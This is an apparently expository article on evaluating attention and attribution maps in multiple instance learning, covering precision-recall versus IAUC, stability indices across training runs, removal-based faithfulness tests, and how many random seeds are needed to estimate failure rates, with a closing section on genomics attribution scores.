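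If bags differ in size, computing the IAUC within each bag and then averaging is safer than pooling all the instances. Attention weights sum to 1 in every bag, so a key instance in a large bag may have less weight than an unimportant one in a small bag. Pooling would count that as an error.

### Precision and recall when key instances are rare

For example, a slide might have 10,000 patches, 100 of which contain tumour. If 5% of the normal patches, or 495, get more attention than any tumour patch, and the tumour patches come next, the IAUC is 0.95. But a pathologist who looked at the 100 patches with the most attention would find no tumour.

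The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) reveals this problem. Precision is the share of highlighted instances that are key, and recall is the share of key instances that the map highlights. A common way to calculate the area is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a key instance appears.

In run 1, the ranking starts A, C, B. Precision is 1/1 at A and 2/3 at B, so the average precision is 0.83. Run 2 scores 1. In run 3, the key instances are in fifth and sixth place, which gives (1/5 + 2/6)/2 = 0.27.

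On the slide, average precision is 0.09. In a bag of 250 instances, half of them key, a ranking with the same fault and the same IAUC of 0.95 would have an average precision of 0.86. The IAUC is correct in both cases, but it measures how well the ranking orders pairs of instances, whereas a person looking for tumour starts at the top of the list.

Haab and colleagues tested both measures on the Gaussian and MNIST MIL tasks while varying the share of key instances from 1% to 50%. AUC-PR dropped considerably as key instances became rarer, while the IAUC hardly changed. At 50%, AUC-PR was always slightly higher than the IAUC. They concluded that the IAUC is suitable for their balanced bags but can mislead when key instances are rare.

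The drop does not mean that attention got worse, because the score of random attention would fall from about 0.5 to about 0.01 over the same range. Random attention's AUC-PR roughly equals the share of key instances, so AUC-PR is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports that share.

The different chance level also affects how many configurations count as unreliable. Haab and colleagues applied their threshold of 0.65 to AUC-PR as well. In their histograms, 23 of the 45 configurations are unreliable by IAUC, but only 14 by AUC-PR. For MNIST AND, the number falls from five to one, and for CyTOF AND, from three to none.

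The threshold probably explains this more than the maps do. If positive AND bags have the stated proportions, 60% of their instances are key, so random attention scores about 0.60, just below the threshold. In the Gaussian MIL task, where the chance level is 0.50, the histograms mark the same three configurations either way.

### Agreement between runs

Without instance labels, an evaluator can compare the runs in pairs. Four measures are common:

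- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the weights themselves. For two maps p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ). It is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that put all their weight on different instances.
- Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between an instance's two ranks and there are n instances without ties, it is 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).
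- Jaccard overlap compares the k instances with the most attention. It is the number of instances in both lists divided by the number in at least one.
- The consistency index also compares the top k but corrects for chance. If the lists share r instances, it is (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)). It is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones.

For the three example runs, with k = 2, the results are:

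| Measure | Runs 1 and 2 | Runs 1 and 3 | Runs 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.94 | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| Jaccard overlap, top 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency index, top 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Runs 2 and 3 have by far the lowest divergence of any pair because both are close to uniform, but their rankings are opposite. If software rescaled each map to the full colour range, A would have the strongest colour in one and the weakest in the other, so maps with a low divergence can look very different to a reader.

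Rank correlation detects the reversal, but it weights the order of the unimportant instances as heavily as the order at the top. Suppose two runs both rank the 100 tumour patches on the 10,000-patch slide first and order everything within the two groups at random. Their correlation would be only about 0.03, although both maps highlight the same tumour.

Jaccard overlap avoids this by comparing only the top k items, but its meaning depends on k. Two random lists that each contain half the bag have an overlap of about 0.33, while two random lists that each contain 5% of it have an overlap of about 0.03. An overlap of 0.33 is no better than chance for the long lists but well above chance for the short ones. For that same overlap, the consistency index is about 0 for the long lists and 0.47 for the short ones.

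Kuncheva introduced this correction in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* for methods that choose which measurements a model should use. The stability of a set of runs is the average index over all pairs of runs. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) reports that Kuncheva suggested a value above 0.5 indicates high stability. This threshold is only a rule of thumb, and it comes from feature selection rather than attention maps.

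### A stability index for the whole set of runs

The consistency index requires lists of equal length. Attention maps often don't provide them, for example when software highlights every patch above a fixed score. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, developed an index that also works for lists of different lengths. For M runs it is:

Φ = 1 − [(1/n) Σ (M/(M − 1)) pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / [(k/n)(1 − k/n)]

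Here pᵢ is the share of runs that highlight instance i, and k is the average list length. The numerator measures how much each instance's selection varies between runs. It is 0 if every instance appears in either all the lists or none. The denominator is the variation expected from random lists of that length.

In the example, the top-two lists are {A, C}, {A, B} and {E, F}. A appears in two of the three lists, D appears in none, and the other instances appear in one each. The numerator is 0.278 and the denominator is 0.222, so Φ = 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. Φ equals the average of the three consistency indices here because the lists have equal length.

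*Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) counts at least 16 stability measures and finds that only this one has all five properties that Nogueira and colleagues require:

- It works for lists of any length.
- It falls when the selection of instances varies more.
- It has fixed limits.
- It reaches its maximum only if all the lists are identical.
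- It corrects for chance.

Nogueira and colleagues also provide confidence intervals and a test for comparing two methods, as *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) notes. An evaluator could use these to check whether one configuration gives more stable maps than another.

A feature such as a gene is the same in every sample, but each bag has its own instances, so to score attention the evaluator has to compute the index Φ for each bag and average the results. Negative values are also less informative with more runs, because the lowest possible value for M runs is −1/(M − 1), which is −1 for two runs but only −0.11 for ten.

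Neighbouring patches of the same tumour may also look almost identical. If one run highlights the left patch and another the right, all the measures above count this as disagreement. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several indices adjusted to give credit for similar items, using all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features. Each adjusted index differed strongly from the unadjusted one. Such an index would suit pathology, but someone has to decide how similar two patches must be to count as the same evidence.

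The maps can agree perfectly across runs and still be wrong. If ten runs all had the same weights as run 3, they would agree completely, but each would have an IAUC of 0.

### Can two different maps both be right?

Low agreement between runs does not prove that a map is wrong, either. If a slide contains tumour in two places, one run may rely on the left area and another on the right. Both predictions would be correct, and each map could accurately show the area its model used.

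In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) found that slides often contain this kind of spare evidence. Using a trained attention model and breast tissue slides from the BRACS dataset, they searched each slide for eight patches that were enough by themselves to preserve the predicted class, with its probability dropping by at most 0.05. They then looked for another such group among the remaining patches.

Slides had an average of 2.2 separate groups, and 73% of slides had at least two. Random groups of eight almost never worked. The experiment used one kind of model and did not compare seeds, so it shows only that different runs could rely on different patches.

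IAUC can't show whether a map describes the model accurately, because it never uses the model's prediction. Suppose a run relies on half of the tumour patches and treats the other half like normal tissue. A map that describes this run perfectly ranks the patches it relies on first and mixes the other tumour patches in with the normal ones, so its IAUC is only 0.75.

A low IAUC can also come from an unfaithful map. In the earlier calculation with inverted attention, the model's positive predictions depended on the key instances, but the map gave them the least attention.

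### What counts as important in AND and XOR bags

In the AND and XOR tasks, even the labels used to compute the IAUC are debatable. Counting populations 1 and 2 as key is reasonable because population 0 doesn't affect the bag's label, but it treats instances with different roles as equally important.

In an AND bag, neither population alone is enough to make the label positive. The label of a positive XOR bag depends partly on the absence of one population, and attention can't highlight absent instances.

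Population 0 may also affect the model's output, even though it is unimportant under the labelling rule. In a model that averages instances, each member of population 0 moves the average of a positive bag closer to that of a negative one.

Instead of assigning importance by convention, an evaluator can change the bag and see what happens to the prediction. Li and Su define two properties of a highlighted group of instances. The group is sufficient if keeping only those instances leaves the prediction nearly unchanged, and necessary if removing them changes it substantially. For a model that has learned the labelling rules exactly, the results would be:

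| Positive bag | Highlighted instances | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL, several key instances | One key instance | Yes | No |
| AND | All of population 1 | No | Yes |
| AND, several from each population | One from each population | Yes | No |
| AND | All of populations 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes |
| XOR, population 1 only | All of population 1 | Yes | Yes |

A map can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so an evaluator needs both.

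### Keeping and removing instances

An evaluator can apply these tests to every run without knowing the key instances:

1. Choose how many instances to highlight, such as the top 5%.
2. Record the model's prediction for the full bag.
3. Keep only the highlighted instances, recalculate the attention weights so that they sum to 1, and record the new prediction.
4. Restore the bag, remove the highlighted instances instead, and record the prediction again.
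5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same number of random instances for comparison.

In the earlier example with four patches, only patch A contained tumour. The table shows the predicted probability of tumour with learned attention and with uniform attention.

| Patches in the bag | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Only A | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All except A | 0.55 | 0.50 |
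| All except B | 0.89 | 0.66 |

With uniform attention, removing A lowers the probability by 0.18, while removing B lowers it by 0.02. The map is unfaithful because it gives both patches the same weight, even though the model depends far more on A. It also doesn't help locate the tumour.

An evaluator can also swap two runs' maps to test whether the runs use different evidence. If each model's prediction changes more when it loses its own highlighted instances than when it loses the other's, the runs probably rely on different parts of the bag. If both models' predictions change most when they lose the same instances, at least one map is misleading.

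*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) applies removal tests to text classifiers. The tests set chosen attention weights to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1, because otherwise the weighted average would shrink towards zero, which the model never encounters in training. They don't need labels for the important words, because they measure whether attention explains the model's decision, even when that decision is wrong.

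One type of model assigned attention weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the most attention changed the predicted class in only about 9–14% of texts. Serrano and Smith suggested that the relevant information often appears in several sentences, any one of which may be enough to predict the class.

They then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and did the same in an order based on gradients. If attention ranked importance well, other rankings should rarely change the decision with fewer removals. But in every model that mixed information between words or sentences before applying attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

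In models without this mixing step, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Standard attention pooling in MIL resembles these models because it also processes each instance separately. Serrano and Smith's more negative results are more relevant to models such as TransMIL, where instances exchange information before the final prediction.

Removal tests can underestimate a good map when a bag contains many key instances. In the July version of the Gaussian MIL task, a positive bag has about 125 key instances, and the prediction of the averaging model with a threshold of 0.41 would change only after about 93 of them were removed. If a test removed only the top 5% of the bag, about 12 instances, even a perfect map's highest-ranked instances would look unnecessary. Removing instances until the decision changes avoids this problem.

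The altered bags may also be unlike anything in the training data. A bag made entirely of tumour patches, for example, could cause an unusual prediction. Comparing the result with random removals of the same size helps but can't rule this out.

### GCE-MIL

Li and Su applied keep and remove tests to nine types of MIL model on nine pathology datasets. Four datasets involved classification, scored by F1, and five involved predicting survival, scored by how well the model ordered patients by risk. They then added their own method, GCE-MIL, to the same models. The table shows the average change in score compared with using the full slide.

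| Highlighted patches | Keep only these | Remove these |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradient saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL selection | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Attention was much better than a random choice of patches, so the weights contained information about what the models used. But the models could not maintain their performance with only the highlighted patches, and they lost little when those patches were missing.

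GCE-MIL trains a model to select its evidence and make a prediction. It measures how well each patch matches eight written descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation" or "mitotic activity". A small network then gives each patch a gate between 0 and 1, which adjusts the patch's influence on the prediction. Training penalises the model if the average gate exceeds 0.05.

The method also encourages selecting patches that together cover all the descriptions. If πᵢ is a patch's gate and rᵢ is its match with one description, the coverage of that description is 1 − Π(1 − πᵢrᵢ). Two fully selected patches with a match of 0.6 give a coverage of 0.84, and a third raises it to only 0.94. Another patch that matches the same description therefore adds less than one that matches a description not yet covered.

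When the trained model analyses a slide, the software selects patches with a gate above 0.5, then adds more until it has covered every description to at least 0.95. Li and Su also require recoverability, meaning that the model should make nearly the same prediction from this yes-or-no selection as from the original gates.

GCE-MIL's selections were more stable across random seeds than the patches with the most attention, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.61 compared with 0.33. If each run selects 5% of the slide's patches, two runs share about three-quarters of their selections instead of half. After correcting for chance, the shared fraction rises from about 0.47 to 0.74.

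The maps also located tumours better on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumour. Li and Su measured the overlap with these outlines using the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The score rose from 0.42 to 0.55 for the attention model of Ilse and colleagues. Comparing the maps with the outlines matters because a model could score well on the keep and remove tests while consistently relying on the wrong tissue.

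The comparison somewhat favours GCE-MIL, because its training encourages the model to work with a small selection, and training with ordinary attention does not. The keep and remove results are also averages over different data splits, so they don't show how faithfulness varies between seeds. GCE-MIL changes the model, so its results can't show that an existing attention map was faithful.

The paper also uses two names for the loss after removing the selected patches and defines them identically, but it reports 0.176 for one and 0.277 for the other. GCE-MIL is well ahead of attention on both, so the direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain.

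Li and Su audited the failures and found that, in most datasets, selections failed the necessity test more often than the sufficiency test, probably because the rest of the slide often contains similar evidence. Li and Su caution that their tests measure what matters to the model, and that pathologists have not verified the selections as causes of the diagnosis.

### Significance tests for highlighted instances

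The test in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, from September 2026, compares highlighted patches with normal tissue in four steps:

1. Select the patches whose attention score exceeds a fixed threshold.
2. For each one, find the most similar patches in a reference set from normal slides, and choose the most central of these as the comparison.
3. Measure the distance between the features of the two patches.
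4. Calculate how likely such a large distance would be if the patches differed only by random noise.

An ordinary test would be invalid because the data determine which patches to compare. Attention may pick out patches that look unusual by chance, which makes the distance too large, while choosing a similar reference makes it too small. Selective inference corrects for both by considering only random variations that would have led to the same choices. Under the test's assumptions, when there is no true difference, it finds one 5% of the time at the usual significance level.

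The correction mattered most when the attention threshold was very strict. In a simulation that selected only the top 0.01% of normal instances, an ordinary test gave far too many false positives, while the new test's false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

The researchers also applied it to CAMELYON16, using slides from one hospital and only tumours large enough to see easily. On normal slides, 3.7% of the 297 highlighted patches differed significantly from their references. On tumour slides, 57.0% of the 1,962 highlighted patches did, compared with 11.7% under a standard correction for the number of possible choices. One tumour slide had a highly rated area that did not differ significantly from normal tissue.

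The 57% figure doesn't measure how much of the tumour the method found, because some highlighted patches may have been normal and the test didn't include tumour patches with low attention. A patch could also differ significantly because of a fold in the tissue or an unusual stain, and a patch that doesn't differ significantly isn't necessarily normal.

The calculation also assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution with the same known variance for every feature. On real slides, the researchers had to estimate that variance from other normal tissue. They tested only nine tumour slides, and they reduced each patch to 192 features to keep the calculation stable.

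The test's main limitation for repeated runs is that it treats the trained model as fixed, so its p-values account for noise in the patches but not for the choice of seed. Another run could highlight different patches that also differ significantly from normal tissue, and the test would not show which patches either model had used. To find out, an evaluator would need to repeat the test for every run and combine it with keep and remove tests.

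## How many training runs are needed

A few good runs are weak evidence that the next one will also be good. The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on how rare a failure they want to detect. Many recent studies train too few to reliably detect a failure that affects one run in ten.

### A protocol for repeated training

An evaluator who has instance labels can estimate how often a configuration's attention fails as follows:

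1. Fix the configuration, the data split and the checkpoint rule, which determines which version of the model to keep from each run.
2. Define a failed run, for example as one with an IAUC below 0.65, and choose the number of runs.
3. Train the configuration with that many new seeds and change nothing else.
4. Score every run on the same test bags.
5. Plot the score of every run.
6. Report how many runs failed, with an interval for the failure rate.

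A bad checkpoint rule can matter more than the seed. When Victor reran the coral study's original code, with its faulty rule, the baseline model's average AUC was 0.41. After 50 training steps on the same data as the other models, its average was 0.84.

The hardware and software should also stay the same. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) reports that results changed with the model of graphics processor and the version of PyTorch, a common software library.

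Some runs may be too inaccurate to use. Leaving them out changes the failure rate, so it is best to report the rate both with and without them.

A small test set makes each run's score noisy, so a run near the threshold could fall on either side of it. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) separates this noise from the differences between seeds. A larger test set reduces the noise, but estimating how much the seeds differ requires more runs.

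If the evaluator can only measure agreement between runs, the confidence interval for average agreement should come from resampling runs, not pairs. Ten runs form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each run appears in nine of them.

### Separating the sources of randomness

One seed often controls several things. In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026), each of ten seeds set the split between training and validation data, the initial weights, the data order and dropout. Varying all four together measures their combined effect but can't show which of them caused a bad run.

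To find the cause of failures, an evaluator can give each source of randomness its own seed. For example, ten sets of initial weights combined with ten data orders make a grid of 100 runs. If one set of initial weights fails with every data order and the other nine never fail, the initial weights are the cause. If ten failures are spread across the grid, neither source is enough to cause a failure by itself.

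Such a grid can be less informative about the failure rate than 100 independent runs. If the initial weights alone decide the outcome, the grid contains only ten independent results. One failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 40%.

To test the effect of the data split, the evaluator can keep the test bags fixed and redraw only the split between training and validation bags. All slides from one patient should stay in the same set.

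Varying one source while holding the others fixed takes less compute, but the result may apply only to those fixed values. Bouthillier and colleagues did this with 200 seeds per source on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. Resampling the data caused the most variation in performance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. The effects were not independent, so adding up their variances would not give the total.

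Other studies found a different balance. Victor combined ten data splits with ten seeds, and for the model that used all the coral measurements, the standard deviation of AUC was 0.05 across both seeds and splits. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained models to choose actions such as clicking and typing. It combined three samples of training data with eight seeds, and the seed by itself accounted for at most 10% of the variation. All three studies measured predictions, so attention failures could have a different main cause.

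Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomizing as many sources of variation as possible, including the data split, but the protocol above keeps the split fixed. The better choice depends on how the results will be used. A hospital that will retrain a model on the same data needs the failure rate for that data, while a researcher who wants to recommend a method for other datasets should use several splits, and preferably several datasets.

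Adding runs on one split can't replace using several splits, because the results of runs that share a split are correlated. If that correlation is ρ, a formula from Bouthillier and colleagues implies that the average of n runs is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 runs give about the same precision as nine independent ones.

### What a set of good runs can rule out

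The following arithmetic comes from basic probability, not from a published study of attention. It assumes that runs are independent and that each fails with the same probability p.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability that none of n runs fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 10% of runs fail, five runs will include no failures 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

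If none of n runs fails, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate p. The 95% limit is the p at which all n runs would have only a 5% chance of succeeding, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is about 3/n.

| Runs | Chance of no failures if 10% of runs fail | 95% upper limit if no run fails | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 30% |
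| 29 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% | 3% |

Five good runs therefore can't rule out a configuration that fails 45% of the time.

Bouthillier and colleagues also arrive at 29 runs, by coincidence. They calculated how many runs of two algorithms are needed to detect that one beats the other 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real difference.

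Small samples can easily miss rare bad seeds. Knopov and Shvai analysed 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their seed. Accuracy averaged 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, but the worst copy was 8 points below the median. About 60% of ten-copy samples contained none of the worst 5%.

### Intervals for the failure rate

If some runs fail, a Wilson interval gives a range of plausible failure rates. For an observed share p̂ in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

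(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), a study of how much benchmark results vary, uses this interval for rates. The table shows how the interval narrows with more runs when 10% of them fail.

| Failed runs | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| 3 of 30 | 3–26% |
| 10 of 100 | 5.5–17% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 8–12% |

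Even 100 runs are too few to firmly classify a configuration if ten of them fail, because the interval extends well to both sides of the 10% cut-off used by Haab and colleagues. The whole interval is below 10% only if four or fewer runs fail, and above 10% only if 16 or more fail. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, a new set of 100 runs would reach the cut-off 55% of the time. Some borderline configurations in their study could therefore change category with new seeds.

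### Why the mean and standard deviation mislead

Suppose 90% of a configuration's runs have an IAUC of 0.95 and 10% have an IAUC of 0.45. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.15. No run has an IAUC near 0.90, and one standard deviation above the mean is 1.05, which is impossible.

Another configuration could have the same mean (0.90) and standard deviation (0.15) without any run falling below the failure threshold of 0.65. This would happen if 31% of its runs scored 0.675 and the other 69% scored 1.

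A summary of five runs may show no sign of a problem. In the first configuration, there is a 59% chance that all five would score 0.95, in which case the evaluator would report a standard deviation of 0.

Splits like this also occur in real training. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, about 40% of the runs on the hardest task scored around 0.09 and 60% around 0.80. Because of this split, the paper reports the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the runs) instead of the mean and standard deviation. But the interquartile mean is 0.56, which also lies between the two groups. A plot of all the runs shows the split directly, although ten seeds are only limited evidence of two separate groups.

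A standard deviation from very few runs is also imprecise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a language model three times with different seeds. Two runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. That interval assumes the scores are normally distributed, which may not hold if, as the paper suggests, the low run is an occasional failure.

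### Testing the winner with new seeds

Choosing the configuration with the fewest failures makes it look more reliable than it is. Suppose five configurations each fail 20% of the time, and an evaluator trains each one five times. Each configuration has a 33% chance of no failures (0.8⁵), so the chance that at least one has none is 1 − (1 − 0.33)⁵, or about 86%. The evaluator would probably choose a configuration with an apparent failure rate of 0%, although it is no better than the others.

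Twenty runs with new seeds would reveal at least one failure 99% of the time. The evaluator should calculate the failure rate from these new runs alone, because the first five were used to choose the configuration. Starting with more runs per configuration also lowers the chance that at least one configuration shows no failures, to 43% with ten runs and 6% with 20.

Choosing the best run has a similar effect. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs scored much higher on validation data than the average run, especially on small datasets.

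The ranking of methods can also depend on the seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared variants of one kind of sparse autoencoder on 34 measures, using three seeds. The same variant scored best with every seed on nine measures, while a different variant scored best with each seed on another nine.

### How many seeds researchers use

Recent papers range from one run to dozens:

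- *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single runs, and describes this as common practice because repeating the training of a large language model is often too expensive.
- *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) uses three seeds and reports averages and best results without error bars.
- *Advancing 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) uses five because five runs are popular in deep-learning research.
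- *Robust Learning on Noisy Graphs via Latent Space Constraints with External Knowledge* (2025) uses ten sets of initial weights on a fixed data split.
- *Crossing the Validation Crisis* uses 50 seeds on real data, each of which also changes the data and splits.

Studies that use few seeds often do so because computing power is limited. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) used five seeds to study how seeds affect language models, and acknowledged that five may be too few for general conclusions. They also cite a 2022 review of 85 language-processing papers, which found potentially risky uses of seeds in more than half. Twenty-four of the papers used a single fixed seed.

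*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) trained small language models with three to six seeds per setting, and calls three "a low bar". In one setting, a run that collapsed to a score of 0.9% appeared only in the last batch of experiments, so stopping earlier would have missed it.

A single run can also be a poor estimate of average performance. In one experiment in *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a single run's error score was within 10% of the average over repeated runs only 14% of the time at the training-set size where results varied most.

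Papers that train several models may still not report how much those models differ. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) observes that recent work often gives only an average over seeds. In pathology, the figure after a "±" sign may not isolate the effect of the seed. In most of Li and Su's tables, it is the standard deviation over five divisions of the data.

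### Cost and a two-stage design

Repeated training takes much less computation for attention pooling than for large language models. Li and Su computed the features of each tissue patch once and saved them, so each run trained only the smaller networks that use those features. Each training job needed only one graphics card. An evaluator with saved features could probably do dozens of runs, even if a language-model developer can do only one.

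Keeping the configuration fixed also saves time. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 results took 21 hours with a single hyperparameter search and 1,070 hours with a separate search for each result. The faster design shows how reliable the chosen configuration is, but not how reliable a configuration from another search would be.

An evaluator with many candidates can save more by training them in two stages. Suppose there are 20 configurations:

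1. Train each one ten times and drop any with two or more failures.
2. Choose two of the remaining configurations and train each 100 times with new seeds.

This takes 400 runs, compared with 2,000 for training every configuration 100 times. The first stage removes most of the very unreliable configurations, but it can't confirm that the others are reliable:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing the first stage |
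|---|---|
| 2% | 98% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 1% |

The second stage needs at least 29 runs to show that the failure rate is below 10%, and 29 are enough only if none of them fails. A configuration with a true failure rate of 2% would get through 29 runs without a failure only 56% of the time. With 100 runs, up to four can fail, and the same configuration would pass 95% of the time. The evaluator should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good would make the configuration seem more reliable than it is.

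Researchers can also use a small pilot to estimate how many runs they need. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds. The researcher measures how much the results vary, decides on the smallest difference worth detecting, and uses both to calculate the number of seeds.

Knopov and Shvai tested a two-stage version of this with their 1,000 image classifiers. They drew two groups of five and used the variation among them to calculate how many runs would give an 80% chance of confirming that the groups' average accuracy differed by less than 1.73 percentage points. They then drew two new groups of that size. All the classifiers had the same configuration, so the groups had no true difference, but the test confirmed that the difference was below 1.73 points only 66% of the time.

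The pilots usually underestimated the variation. In half of them, the estimate was nine or fewer runs per group, when 12 were needed. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised the success rate to 80%, but also raised the average total, including the pilot, from 34 runs to 50.

A pilot is even less useful for rare attention failures. If 10% of runs fail, a pilot of five will usually contain no failures, so it won't show how much the results can vary. It is safer to decide which failure rate would be unacceptable and train enough runs to rule it out.

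## Choosing models by explanation quality as well as accuracy

Counting failed runs helps only if researchers can recognise them. The IAUC requires instance labels, so when there are none, researchers need other criteria to use alongside accuracy. Genomics researchers have gone furthest in developing these criteria.

A typical genomic model reads a stretch of DNA and predicts, for example, whether a certain protein will bind to it. Proteins recognise short patterns called motifs, often 6 to 20 letters long. An attribution map gives each letter an importance score, and biologists search the high-scoring letters for motifs. These maps usually come from gradients rather than attention, but as with attention, models with similar accuracy can produce maps of very different quality.

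### Good predictions do not guarantee good maps

In *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021) used synthetic DNA, so they knew which letters mattered. They compared several kinds of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting noise in its training data. Models that predicted new sequences better did not necessarily have better attribution maps.

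Unlike earlier work, the study found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality. Well-tuned conventional regularisation gave accurate predictions and good maps. It did about as well as manifold mixup, a more elaborate method that trains the network on blends of its internal representations. Choosing models by explanation quality as well therefore need not reduce accuracy much.

*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) explains how an accurate model can produce poor maps. Training rewards accuracy but not smoothness, so a network may learn a function with many small, sharp bumps. These bumps can dominate the gradient, which measures local slope. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11.

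### A consistency score that needs no ground truth

*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores for choosing among accurate networks. Both are calculated by comparing the attribution maps that one trained network gives for different sequences, so they need neither ground truth nor extra seeds. Both rely on the assumption that a real motif will appear in the maps of many sequences, while noise will not.

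The simpler score uses k-mers, which are strings of k letters:

1. Compute an attribution map for each test sequence.
2. Keep the top 10% of positions in each map, and extend each highlighted stretch by two letters.
3. Find the share p of each six-letter string within these stretches.
4. Find the share q of each string in the complete sequences.
5. Calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q).

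Suppose there were only four possible strings, each making up 25% of the DNA. If the highlighted stretches contained them in the same proportions, the score would be 0. If one string made up 70% of the highlighted stretches and the others 10% each, the score would be 0.45, using natural logarithms.

The second score, k-attr-mean, uses the attribution values themselves:

1. Adjust the gradients so that the scores for the four possible letters at each position sum to zero.
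2. Average these scores over three neighbouring positions.
3. Plot each average as a point in three dimensions, which are enough for four numbers that sum to zero.
4. Keep the points in the top 10% of each map, and describe each one's direction from the origin with two angles.
5. Make a histogram of the directions, giving more weight to points farther from the origin.
6. Measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the histogram and a blurred copy of it.

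Recurring motifs produce tight clusters of directions. Blurring changes these a lot, so the score is high.

### How well the scores tracked the truth

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the scores on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained at least three motifs from a core set, and negative sequences contained other motifs. They trained 390 networks, using 15 seeds for each of 26 settings. The settings differed in which of seven training methods they used, whether they included batch normalisation (which rescales signals inside the network), and whether the first layer used the common ReLU activation function or an exponential one.

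They kept the 327 networks with an AUC of at least 0.97 and measured each one's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average attribution on the true motifs divided by the average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere. At a ratio of 1, the true motifs get no more attribution on average than the strongest false positives.

Accuracy did not correlate with this ratio among the accurate networks. Both consistency scores roughly followed the ratio, but the paper gives no correlation coefficients. The table below shows rank correlations calculated from the paper's averages for the 26 settings.

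| Criterion | All 26 settings | 13 with ReLU | 13 with exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (accuracy) | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| k-mer score | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| k-attr-mean score | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

k-attr-mean mainly separates the two activation functions, which makes it look like much the best guide across all the settings. Every exponential setting scored higher on it than every ReLU setting, and the exponential settings also had better maps, with an average ratio of 2.10 compared with 0.99. Earlier research had found that exponential activation helps. k-attr-mean did not usefully rank the ReLU settings, but accuracy and the k-mer score did. With only 13 settings in each group, correlations below about 0.55 could easily be due to chance.

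The scores are also better at rejecting poor settings than at finding the best one. The setting with the highest k-attr-mean had the tenth-highest ratio out of 26, at 1.78 compared with 2.98 for the best setting. A researcher could use the score to make a shortlist, but would need other evidence to choose from it.

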